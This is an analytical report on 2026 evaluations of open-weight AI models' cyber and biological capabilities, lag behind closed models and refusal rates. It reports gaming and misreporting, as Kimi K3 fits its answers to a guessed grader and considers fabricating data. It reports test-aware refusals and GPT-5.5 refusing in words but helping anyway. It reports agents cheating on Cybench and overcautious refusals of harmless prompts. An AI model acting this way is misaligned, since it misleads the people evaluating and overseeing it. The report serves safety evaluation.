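The choice of tests explains most of that disagreement. V4 Pro was ahead of Opus 4.6 or within five points of it on six of CAISI's nine benchmarks. It fell 14 to 17 points behind on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber challenges, none of which DeepSeek had reported. Private questions and harder questions could each produce this pattern, and nine benchmarks are too few to separate the two effects. PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 use questions that the public can't see, which suggests that V4 Pro's training had fitted it to well-known public tests, though CAISI describes the cyber benchmark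 as public. All three are also among the hardest tests in the set, while scores on the mathematics tests are so close to the maximum that they could hardly show a gap.

Four weeks later, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. They used Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. The index also uses item response theory, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, but it estimates a difficulty for each benchmark, while CAISI estimates one for each task.

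Epoch AI defines catching up more loosely. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculates them many times from resampled data and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Turner's *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a newsletter on biology and AI, rightly called this definition generous. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

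CAISI and Epoch AI also measure lag from different dates. CAISI's comparison with GPT-5 counts from the release of the earlier model, while Epoch AI counts from the last day on which that model's level was still the best available. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released that November). The best available score had barely risen between those two releases, so Kimi K2.6 was eight months behind by CAISI's method but only five by Epoch AI's. If the 5% rule is applied as well, Kimi K2.6 might count as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, since the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap heavily.

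The first way of counting seems better for anyone preparing for misuse, because they need to know how long they have between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and the first downloadable model that has it.

CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones. When Epoch AI compared the two countries in January 2026, it found that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. That is close to CAISI's figure, but the average includes much longer gaps than those of 2026.

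| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese and US models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese and US models, five domains, some private tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| UK AISI, August 2026 | Best open and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
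| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The UK AISI estimate comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and the October estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. These two estimates are the most relevant to hazards because they measure only cyber ability.

Even with the same counting rule, the estimated lag depends on which tests are used. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) measured from the first closed model to reach the same score on another public index and found GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with a model that was six months old.

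All of these figures probably understate how far open-weight models trail the best existing models, since developers of closed models hold some back. The figures can be used to estimate roughly when an open-weight model will match a closed one, but not whether it is dangerous. That also requires a developer's determination that the closed model has reached a risk threshold. OpenAI announced in early September 2026 that Astra had reached its "Critical" cyber level. If the lag stays between four and eight months, an open-weight model with similar abilities would arrive between January and May 2027, without OpenAI's safeguards.

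### Objections and CAISI's methods

The September evaluation is easiest to criticize for its political framing. Lutnick announced it by saying "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm's blog, objected that the government had built the conclusion into the mandate by presuming that adversaries' systems pose risks, but accepted that the security weaknesses appeared genuine. There seems to be little other published criticism of this kind.

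The objection applies more to the press release than to the measurements. CAISI has published results that don't flatter the United States, including V4 Pro's lower costs and the strong cyber scores of gpt-oss relative to DeepSeek. The V4 Pro evaluation doesn't quote a cabinet member and reads like a technical note. Careful measurement doesn't remove the remaining bias, which is in the choice of models and questions.

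A critic could also say that CAISI picked benchmarks on which DeepSeek does badly. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. Outsiders cannot verify this, and the tests it reported did change between December and May. Still, the alternative was to rely on benchmarks that DeepSeek had picked.

Because PortBench is private, outsiders can't rerun it, check its questions for errors or see whether it suits American models, but developers can't train on its questions either. CAISI partly makes up for this by publishing how it runs its tests. For V4 Pro, it gave the hardware, settings, agent software and computing budget per task, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result to check that it had set the model up correctly. In July 2026, CAISI and the British government's institute jointly tested Kimi K3's cyber abilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary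 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

AI agents can cheat on public tests, as CAISI described in a post. Agents working on Cybench searched the internet for published solutions, and in one case they found a flag accidentally left in a configuration file. Getting a flag this way doesn't show that an agent can hack, so Cybench scores may be too high if the tester doesn't read the transcripts. In separate guidance on statistics, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. The 32% in V4 Pro's cyber row is its accuracy on a fixed set, but readers tend to take it as accuracy on all such questions.

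In judging hazard, I would put more weight on elicitation (how fully a test draws out what a model can do), which the critics mostly don't address. CAISI gave every model the same agent software and a fixed budget, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show the most each model can do. It reported no fine-tuned version of V4 Pro, so the model's cyber score is a lower bound on what a capable attacker could get from the weights.

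DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Chinese officials do not appear to have replied publicly to CAISI's evaluations. Chinese officials did respond to a different American accusation, that Chinese companies were copying US models. In PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, a Chinese official calls those claims groundless and urges the United States to "respect facts, discard prejudice".

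## 2026: biology scoreboards and the laboratory trial that tested their meaning

CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek and Kimi contain no results on biological hazards. SecureBio, the nonprofit that co-created VCT, filled much of that gap in 2026. In June, it opened a public dashboard with its test scores for models from nine companies. The dashboard covers more than three years and over a dozen measures, from VCT to newer tests in which a model works as an agent. Open Philanthropy had recommended an $18,550 grant towards it.

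SecureBio tests every model with identical settings. This makes its scores comparable, which results from different testers often aren't, but it doesn't show the most each model can do.

The dashboard also combines the scores into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the method behind Epoch AI's index of general ability. The index is useful for following a trend, but no value on it marks a level of danger. It also covers only what its component tests cover, so it does not measure whether a person can keep cells alive in a dish unless one of those tests does.

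SecureBio has financial ties to some of the companies it scores. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that it licenses its tests to several leading developers and has supplied them with training data and lists of dangerous topics to filter out. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, also helped pay for VCT, according to its *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. SecureBio has still published unflattering results about companies it works with, including OpenAI and xAI.

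### Agents that design DNA

The Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) tests whether a model can carry out steps on the way to assembling a virus's DNA. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, gave eight models a computer with biology software and set them three tasks:

- In Fragment Design, the model divides a long DNA sequence into pieces that a commercial supplier can make and that will join up correctly.
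- In Screening Evasion, it also disguises the pieces so that suppliers' screening software doesn't recognise them.
- In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes the code for a laboratory robot to join the pieces together.

Software checks the answers and gives partial credit. For comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a PhD or similar experience and at least two years of Python programming, and gave them up to five hours per task.

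| Model | Weights | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 1.00 (refused over half) | Refused all | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0.91 | Refused all | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5 | Open | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Human experts (average) | – | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

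Both open-weight models beat the experts' average on all three tasks. These included Screening Evasion, the most plainly hazardous, which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, also did this task and got the highest score. None of the eight models came from DeepSeek, Z.ai or xAI.

The gap between models and experts is probably smaller than the table suggests. Only 9 to 13 experts took each task, and all three tasks are programming exercises. Liu and colleagues point out that biologists normally design DNA fragments by hand or with a dedicated tool, and that some experts lost marks through coding errors. Screening Evasion is the fairest of the three comparisons because it depends more on biological creativity. On that task, Kimi K2.5 outscored 69% of the experts and Qwen3.5 outscored 92%.

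### BioTIER and the models that answer

SecureBio also measures willingness. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put 542 prompts, divided into three groups, to 52 models from ten developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Z.ai and xAI. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand, and each went through three rounds of expert review.

| Group | Prompts | Example of a topic | Who should get an answer |
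|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Getting round the screening of DNA orders | Nobody, apart from vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | General methods of virus engineering | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Telling vaccine antibodies from those left by an infection | Everyone |

A model can't score well overall by refusing everything, because it would get a perfect score on the first two groups but fail the harmless third group.

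Marshall and colleagues sent each prompt to each model ten times, as a single message without a jailbreak or tools. Three small models then voted on whether each reply contained the substance of the requested answer. Replies that did counted as answers even if they included a warning, and vague generalities counted as refusals.

The table gives results for the 398 prompts in the first two groups, which a model should refuse when a member of the public asks. The last column comes from the first round of tests and counts a prompt as answered if the model refused it in at most six of the ten tries. Most of these counts are calculated from the paper's breakdown by theme.

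| Model | Weights | Refusal rate, April to June | Refusal rate, 2 July | Prompts answered, of 398 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 94.9% | 95.0% | 22 |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 80.2% | 68.0% | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67.2% | 52.3% | 137 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% | Not repeated | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 45.5% | 73.5% | 226 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% | Not repeated | 284 |
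| Qwen3.5 397B | Open | 30–50% | Not repeated | 292 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | Under 30% | Not repeated | 322 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | Under 30% | Not repeated | 324 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 5.6% | Not repeated | 379 |

No open-weight model refused even half of these prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 models have closed weights, but they refused only 9% to 12%. In May 2026, Grok 4.20 refused more of the prompts than any model from OpenAI or Google, although users had found in July 2025 that Grok 4 would answer almost anything.

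SecureBio decided which prompts a model "should" refuse, and some of its choices are debatable. For example, a wildlife biologist might reasonably ask how to isolate virus from bat droppings, which is one of the dual-use prompts. The strictest models also refused some harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on the dangerous prompts, 96.4%, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, while most models answered over 98%. The harmless prompts it refused were mostly on topics close to dangerous ones, such as how pathogens evolve.

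Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models answered all twelve prompts on one dangerous theme, which the researchers don't name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, with six.

A refusal rate can also mislead because a model may refuse in words and help anyway. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on a protein-design workflow, the model sometimes declined the task, proposed a safer alternative and then gave information that solved the original problem. BioTIER's grading should catch some of this, since the graders look for substantive help. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) argue that refusal rates rank leading models in the wrong order on biological research prompts.

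### The same name, a different model

Marshall and colleagues retested four closed models on 2 July, five to seven weeks after the first tests, using the same prompts and grading. Only Claude Opus 4.8 refused at the same rate as before. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose 28 points, while GPT-5.5's fell 15 points and Grok 4.20's fell 12, although none of the models had changed its name.

The cause of Gemini's fall is fairly clearly a filter in Google's API, which produced none of the model's refusals in May and nearly all of them in July. Gemini's answers to the harmless prompts barely changed, so Google made it much more restrictive with little effect on ordinary users. The falls for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 are harder to explain from outside.

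A refusal score for a hosted model therefore needs a date, because an old score may now be too high or too low. A downloaded copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro won't change this way unless its owner alters it.

### Whether permissive open models undo closed safeguards

SecureBio claims in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that even the best closed-model safeguards offer little practical security if highly capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. It estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones, the same lag as Epoch AI's average for general ability.

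Marshall and colleagues tested this by counting how many dangerous prompts a person could get answered by trying several models. DeepSeek V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts, and the best combination of models answered only 388. The four closed models re-run in July together answered about 60%, and Claude Opus 4.8 added nothing to that total.

These counts overstate how much the models help, because BioTIER scores a wrong answer the same as a right one. Marshall and colleagues write that a leading model's 96% refusal rate matters far less if a "comparably capable" model refuses only 6%, but they did not test such a pair. V3.1, which refused 6%, was already an old model, released in August 2025, and CAISI placed even its successor, V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier.

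ABC-Bench is better evidence for SecureBio's claim. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 disguised DNA sequences better than most of the experts did, so someone refused by Claude or GPT-5.4 could have got competent help from a free download. SecureBio is right about help that open models can already give, but safeguards still work for help that only the newest closed models can give, until open models catch up. Even a lag of a few months could give DNA suppliers time to improve their screening.

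Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a minimum set of requests that their models should refuse. That would work for hosted models but not for open-weight ones, whose users can remove the refusals. Their other proposal, to leave the most dangerous material out of the training data, suits open-weight models better because users cannot easily restore the missing knowledge, though it would not change models that people have already downloaded.

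### Why 60% and 52% cannot be ranked

In April 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio a week's access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters turned off. The later version scored 52.0% on VCT, the highest of any model SecureBio had tested. Eight months earlier, xAI had reported in its model card that Grok 4 scored 60%, so Grok 4 seems to have already done better.

It may not have, because the two models answered different questions. GPT-5.5 took all 322 questions, while Grok 4 took only those without images. A score of 52.0% on the full test is about 167 correct answers, and GPT-5.5 could have reached that total in many ways. If the text-only set has 101 questions, these are some of them:

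| Score on the 101 text-only questions | Score on the other 221 questions | Score on the full test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 52% |
| 60% | 48% | 52% |
| 71% | 43% | 52% |
| 80% | 39% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 could therefore have scored lower than Grok 4 on the text-only questions, the same or much higher. If models find the image questions harder, which is plausible, GPT-5.5's text-only score was above 52%. SecureBio plots text-only scores on a separate chart, and those are the scores to compare.

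Even then, the comparison would be rough. xAI ran its own test, and the API and web versions of Grok 4 scored 11 points apart on the same questions, more than the 8 points between Grok 4 and GPT-5.5.

Comparing each model with people is safer. Both scored more than twice the virologists' average, and GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who took the test. This will make further gains on VCT hard to interpret, and SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* lists assessing models that exceed all human experts among the field's pressing problems.

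Refusals complicate comparisons on SecureBio's other tests. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on a test about particularly worrying human pathogens and refused almost nothing. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions and scored higher on the rest, which may have been easier.

### Epoch AI's critique

A fair comparison would still leave open what a high score means. Ho and Berg took up that question in June 2025, when they reviewed the biology tests of eight AI developers for Epoch AI. They found no information on whether four of them, DeepSeek, xAI, Alibaba and Mistral, had run any such tests. (xAI published its Grok 4 results two months later.)

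Ho and Berg found the public benchmarks easy to interpret, but quickly saturated and often artificial. ProtocolQA, for example, asks a model to find an error deliberately inserted into a published laboratory procedure, but a real attacker could look up the correct procedure. Many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz. They considered VCT much more informative because it asks about the practical problems of virology.

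The private tests had the opposite fault, since outsiders could not tell what they measured. In one Anthropic trial, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its level for serious concern at five times that, or 125%. This makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic did not explain the scale. Ho and Berg accepted that developers must keep some details secret, but thought that explaining the scale could hardly help a terrorist.

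Their broader objection is that these tests are done at a keyboard. Sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons point to manual skill learned only by doing, and to the cost and difficulty of getting a suitable laboratory without attracting attention. The tests barely measure either obstacle. Ho and Berg did not think this proved the sceptics right. Virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and plenty of people already have access to laboratories.

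Ho and Berg concluded that a low score is reassuring but a high one is "highly ambiguous", much as Li and colleagues had said of WMDP. Reducing the ambiguity would probably take trials in real laboratories, but Ho and Berg warned that a trial that supplies the equipment may make the work look easier than it is, while one that lasts only a few weeks may make it look harder.

On 17 February 2026, Mueller and Donoughe of SecureBio wrote that it was still an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk. The largest public experiment on that question came out the next day.

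### 153 novices in a laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

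The tasks modelled reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants first practised measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble two pieces of circular DNA and produce an adeno-associated virus, which laboratories use to carry genes into cells. A fifth task was to measure RNA.

Hong and colleagues told participants what to achieve but didn't tell them how or teach them the techniques. Participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The AI group could use any of the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. These included o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on VCT. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models partly for their VCT scores, so the trial was a fairly direct test of what such scores mean for beginners.

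The trial was also careful. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, and the people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies would presumably welcome a reassuring result, helped fund the trial. It had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, but no authority over the design.

Hardly anyone in either group finished all three core tasks.

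| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | No significant difference (P = 0.76) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | Just short of significance (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, those who attended at least 90% of sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | Significant (P = 0.025) |

Access to AI made no significant difference to any single task across the full groups, but it seemed to help people make progress. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

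The low completion rates also made the main result very uncertain. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI access therefore probably helps, but it may have no benefit, and it is unlikely to multiply the chance of success by much more than two and a half. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome, but it is the better guide to how large the effect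 could be.

The chat logs may help explain why models that beat virologists on written tests helped novices so little. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA assembly task they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that are hard for beginners to notice. Heavier use of AI did not predict success at cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

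### Replies to the trial

SecureBio's best VCT score rose from 43.8% in April 2025 to 52.0% in April 2026, which suggests that the models have improved. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

Better models would help more with some obstacles than with others. In the trial, the DNA assembly task went badly partly because the models got sequences and materials wrong. On ABC-Bench's Fragment Design task, which tests a closely related skill, Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score when it didn't refuse, and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75. A novice using a 2026 model might therefore get further with DNA assembly. There is less reason to expect a big change in sterile technique, which people may learn better from a video.

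Experienced scientists might also gain more than novices, because they know what to ask, can spot a wrong answer and already have the manual skills. Three of SecureBio's biologists spent about 22 hours questioning the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. They judged that its tendency to withhold practical details would probably make it less useful to novices, but that it could still help an experienced person with research directions and bottlenecks. This is expert opinion, not a measurement. The trial can't show whether experienced scientists gain more, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

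The most concrete reply comes from ABC-Bench, in which Liu and colleagues had o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, run a real DNA assembly on a laboratory robot. An assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, photographs of the robot's deck and the positions of the materials. The model wrote the code, and the assistant loaded it and passed back any error messages until the code ran. Sequencing confirmed that the DNA had assembled correctly in all three trials.

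This worked when most of the novices failed because the robot did the manual work and the kit supplied the right materials, including a ready-made piece of DNA for checking that the method works. Progress in AI can't explain the difference, because the model used, o4-mini, dates from mid-2025 and was also available to the people in the trial.

That makes the result important for people with access to laboratory robots, but it covers one routine step under favourable conditions. SecureBio cautions in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* that its findings do not show that AI has definitively made bioweapons easier to develop.

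### What a high score justifies

Suppose an outside group reports a VCT score of 55% for a new open-weight model whose developer has published no threshold determination. The score would be good evidence that the model answers practical virology questions better than the experts who took the test. Nobody could then argue that the model is safe because its virology knowledge is too limited.

The score would not show that a novice could make a virus with the model's help. In the trial, 77 people had a laboratory, materials and models that beat most virologists on the same test, and only 4 of them finished the core tasks. The score also would not show that the model is more dangerous than a rival that scored 50% when tested by someone else.

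However, the trial does not show that the new model is safe. It was too small to rule out a doubling of the odds, it tested beginners, and it did not include any model from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Z.ai or xAI.

Better evidence would come from testing a copy of the model fine-tuned never to refuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then from a laboratory trial with both novices and experienced scientists. An outsider can do both with an open-weight model, but the trial would be slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. By then, all three companies had released newer models.

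## July and August 2026: GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In the summer of 2026, two Beijing companies each released what was probably the strongest open-weight model at the time. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights eleven days later. Outside testers, including two governments, focused on whether the models could hack.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

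CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, as it had with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It found the model's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
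| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | No result | 32% (partly estimated) |

CTF-Archive is the set of 285 capture-the-flag challenges that CAISI had already used on V4 Pro. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, is closer to real attacks. It uses 41 post-2023 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the flaw's patch, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Criminals can do much the same when a company publishes a fix that many users have not yet installed.

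Each task has up to 16 flags, which mark progress towards a full attack. The first flags are for reaching the flawed code and crashing the program. Later flags require reading and writing the program's memory at will, and then controlling which instructions it runs. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any code on the target.

The ExploitBench score is the percentage of available flags that a model captures, so GLM-5.2's 21.4% doesn't mean it built working attacks on a fifth of the flaws. A model that captured the five easiest of 16 flags on every task would score 31% without completing any attacks.

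GLM-5.2 scored about four-fifths as high as Opus 4.8 on the CTF-Archive puzzles but only a little over half as high on ExploitBench. If ExploitBench is the better guide to real attacks, GLM-5.2 was further behind Opus 4.8 than its CTF-Archive score suggested.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's willingness to help an attacker depended on how the request was framed. It refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a criminal motive, it never refused in up to 300 turns. An attacker can therefore get help by asking without stating a malicious purpose. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its refusals.

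CAISI's biology test measured only whether models answered sensitive questions and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the US models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models. GLM-5.2 refused about a third of the prompts it should have refused in SecureBio's BioTIER test, a similar result. CAISI measured detail by looking for relevant keywords in each answer. It states that the test does not assess accuracy, so an answer with the right keywords and the wrong method could score well.

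Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, but it claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, CAISI's private coding test, and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI's report quotes Z.ai's claims about the model but includes no reply from the company to the findings.

None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, whereas DeepSeek's models had been easy to hijack in 2025. This was one clearly good result for Z.ai, though it concerns the security of the model's users rather than misuse.

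### Kimi K3, four days before the weights

Moonshot AI's launch post of 16 July, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists 35 benchmark results in coding, office work, reasoning and vision. None covers hacking, biological or chemical hazards, or safeguards. Moonshot promised in the post to release the full weights by 27 July, and it set that date before any outside group could publish a hazard test.

UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July comparing K3's cyber abilities with those of GLM-5.2 and the leading US models, which they did not name. Shen (2026) reports the US average on ExploitBench in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

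| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a simulated network attack, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, of 10 attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score is 24% here, up from the 21.4% CAISI reported two weeks earlier. Neither agency explained the change. If every task has all 16 flags, the difference is about 17 flags out of 656, which is small but slightly more than chance would usually produce. K3 leads GLM-5.2 by either 8 points or nearly 11, depending on which score is right.

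K3's 32% came entirely from partial progress. It could often trigger a flaw and sometimes do more, but it never gained full control of the target, which the leading US models did on about half the tasks. The practical difference is large because an attacker can do far more with arbitrary code execution than with a crash.

### The simulated network

The network test, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines on four connected subnetworks and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to work through a chain of 32 steps. According to TechInformed, it first has to survey the network and break into web software, then steal passwords, move between machines, tamper with the system that builds the company's software, and finally steal data.

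The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 on average does not mean K3 did half the work. But it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They name no earlier open-weight model that had completed the test, though four closed models had.

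The simulation is easier than most real attacks in several ways:

- Nobody defends the network, and it has no defensive software.
- A model loses nothing by doing things that would set off alarms.
- The designers built in a path to the end, so there is always a way through.

The test also gives K3 initial access, which a real attacker would have to obtain, perhaps with a stolen password. One success in ten is therefore weak evidence about attacks on a well-run company, but fairly direct evidence about attacks on a small firm with old software and no security monitoring.

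The success rate is very uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate is 10%, someone who tried K3 on seven equally weak networks would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding on at least one. A 90% failure rate may not deter an attacker who can choose among thousands of targets.

For a criminal choosing a tool, the gap between K3 and GPT or Claude is probably smaller than the table shows. The testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, but the versions on sale have these safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

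UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary. Because of how K3 was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They also capped each network attempt at 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), which could limit a model that reasons at length.

### Irregular's tests

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports the governments' ranking. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, ran K3 itself on three sets of tasks. The Atomic Tasks are separate technical problems, such as forging a security certificate or exploiting a browser. CyScenarioBench consists of multi-stage attacks, and FrontierCyber requires finding new security flaws in real targets.

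K3 solved several of the Atomic Tasks and became the first open-weight model that Irregular had seen complete a CyScenarioBench challenge. GLM-5.2 had often surveyed the target or got through an early stage, but it never completed a challenge. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on CyScenarioBench, and closed models began to solve its challenges only in early 2026. On FrontierCyber, K3 and GLM-5.2 both made progress, but neither had a confirmed success.

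This makes K3's complete run through the simulated network look less like a fluke. In both tests, K3 sustained a long attack where GLM-5.2 had failed or fallen further behind. Irregular thinks the remaining gap to the best closed models is due less to knowledge than to reliability over long tasks. It did not publish how many tasks or attempts each set involved, so its results rank the models without showing how far apart they are.

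### A model preoccupied with its grader

K3 often wrote about how a tester would grade it, which makes its scores harder to interpret. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by LatchBio, a company that publishes biology benchmarks for AI agents, covers 2,544 runs on the company's biology tasks. K3 mentioned a grader, a reference answer or how the test was made in about 61% of them. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, 10% to 14% for the GPT-5.6 models and zero for Grok 4.5.

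K3 sometimes referred to an evaluation even when nothing in the task mentioned a test. LatchBio's benchmark of biosecurity requests, BioSecBench-Refusal, has one version that tells the model to save its answer for evaluation and another that removes every such hint. K3 referred to an evaluation in 26% of runs on the first version and 29% on the second.

In some runs, K3 guessed the answer the test's author wanted and then looked for a method that would produce it. In one, its analysis gave 17.49, but it considered reporting 17.45 because that fitted its guess. It also considered inventing plausible data to satisfy a checker.

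This could make K3's scores too high if it guesses answers without doing the science. LatchBio found the opposite on its own benchmarks, where runs with this kind of reasoning tended to score lower. They also used about four times as many tokens. K3 may therefore have been wasting some of its budget, and a tester who caps tokens, as the two governments did, could underestimate what it can do. (The lower scores could also have another cause, since harder questions might make K3 both guess more and fail more.)

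K3's refusal rates are less trustworthy too. When told to send orders for restricted DNA to suppliers that don't screen them, K3 refused, but it reasoned that this was presumably a safety test and that refusing was the way to pass. A model that refuses for this reason might help someone it believed to be a real customer. But K3 seems to suspect a test almost anywhere, so it may also refuse in ordinary use.

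LatchBio counted these references by searching the models' written reasoning for set phrases. This search would miss a model that suspected a test without writing so, and LatchBio is fairly confident that other models do this. K3's 61% therefore shows that it mentions its suspicions unusually often, though it may not suspect tests more often than other models do.

### How the host changes the result

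Agarwal (2026) tested K3 in two setups for *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, a small audit for Anzen Research. One was Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and Moonshot's filter active. The other was a copy of the weights on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no filter.

| Measure | Moonshot's service | Other host |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
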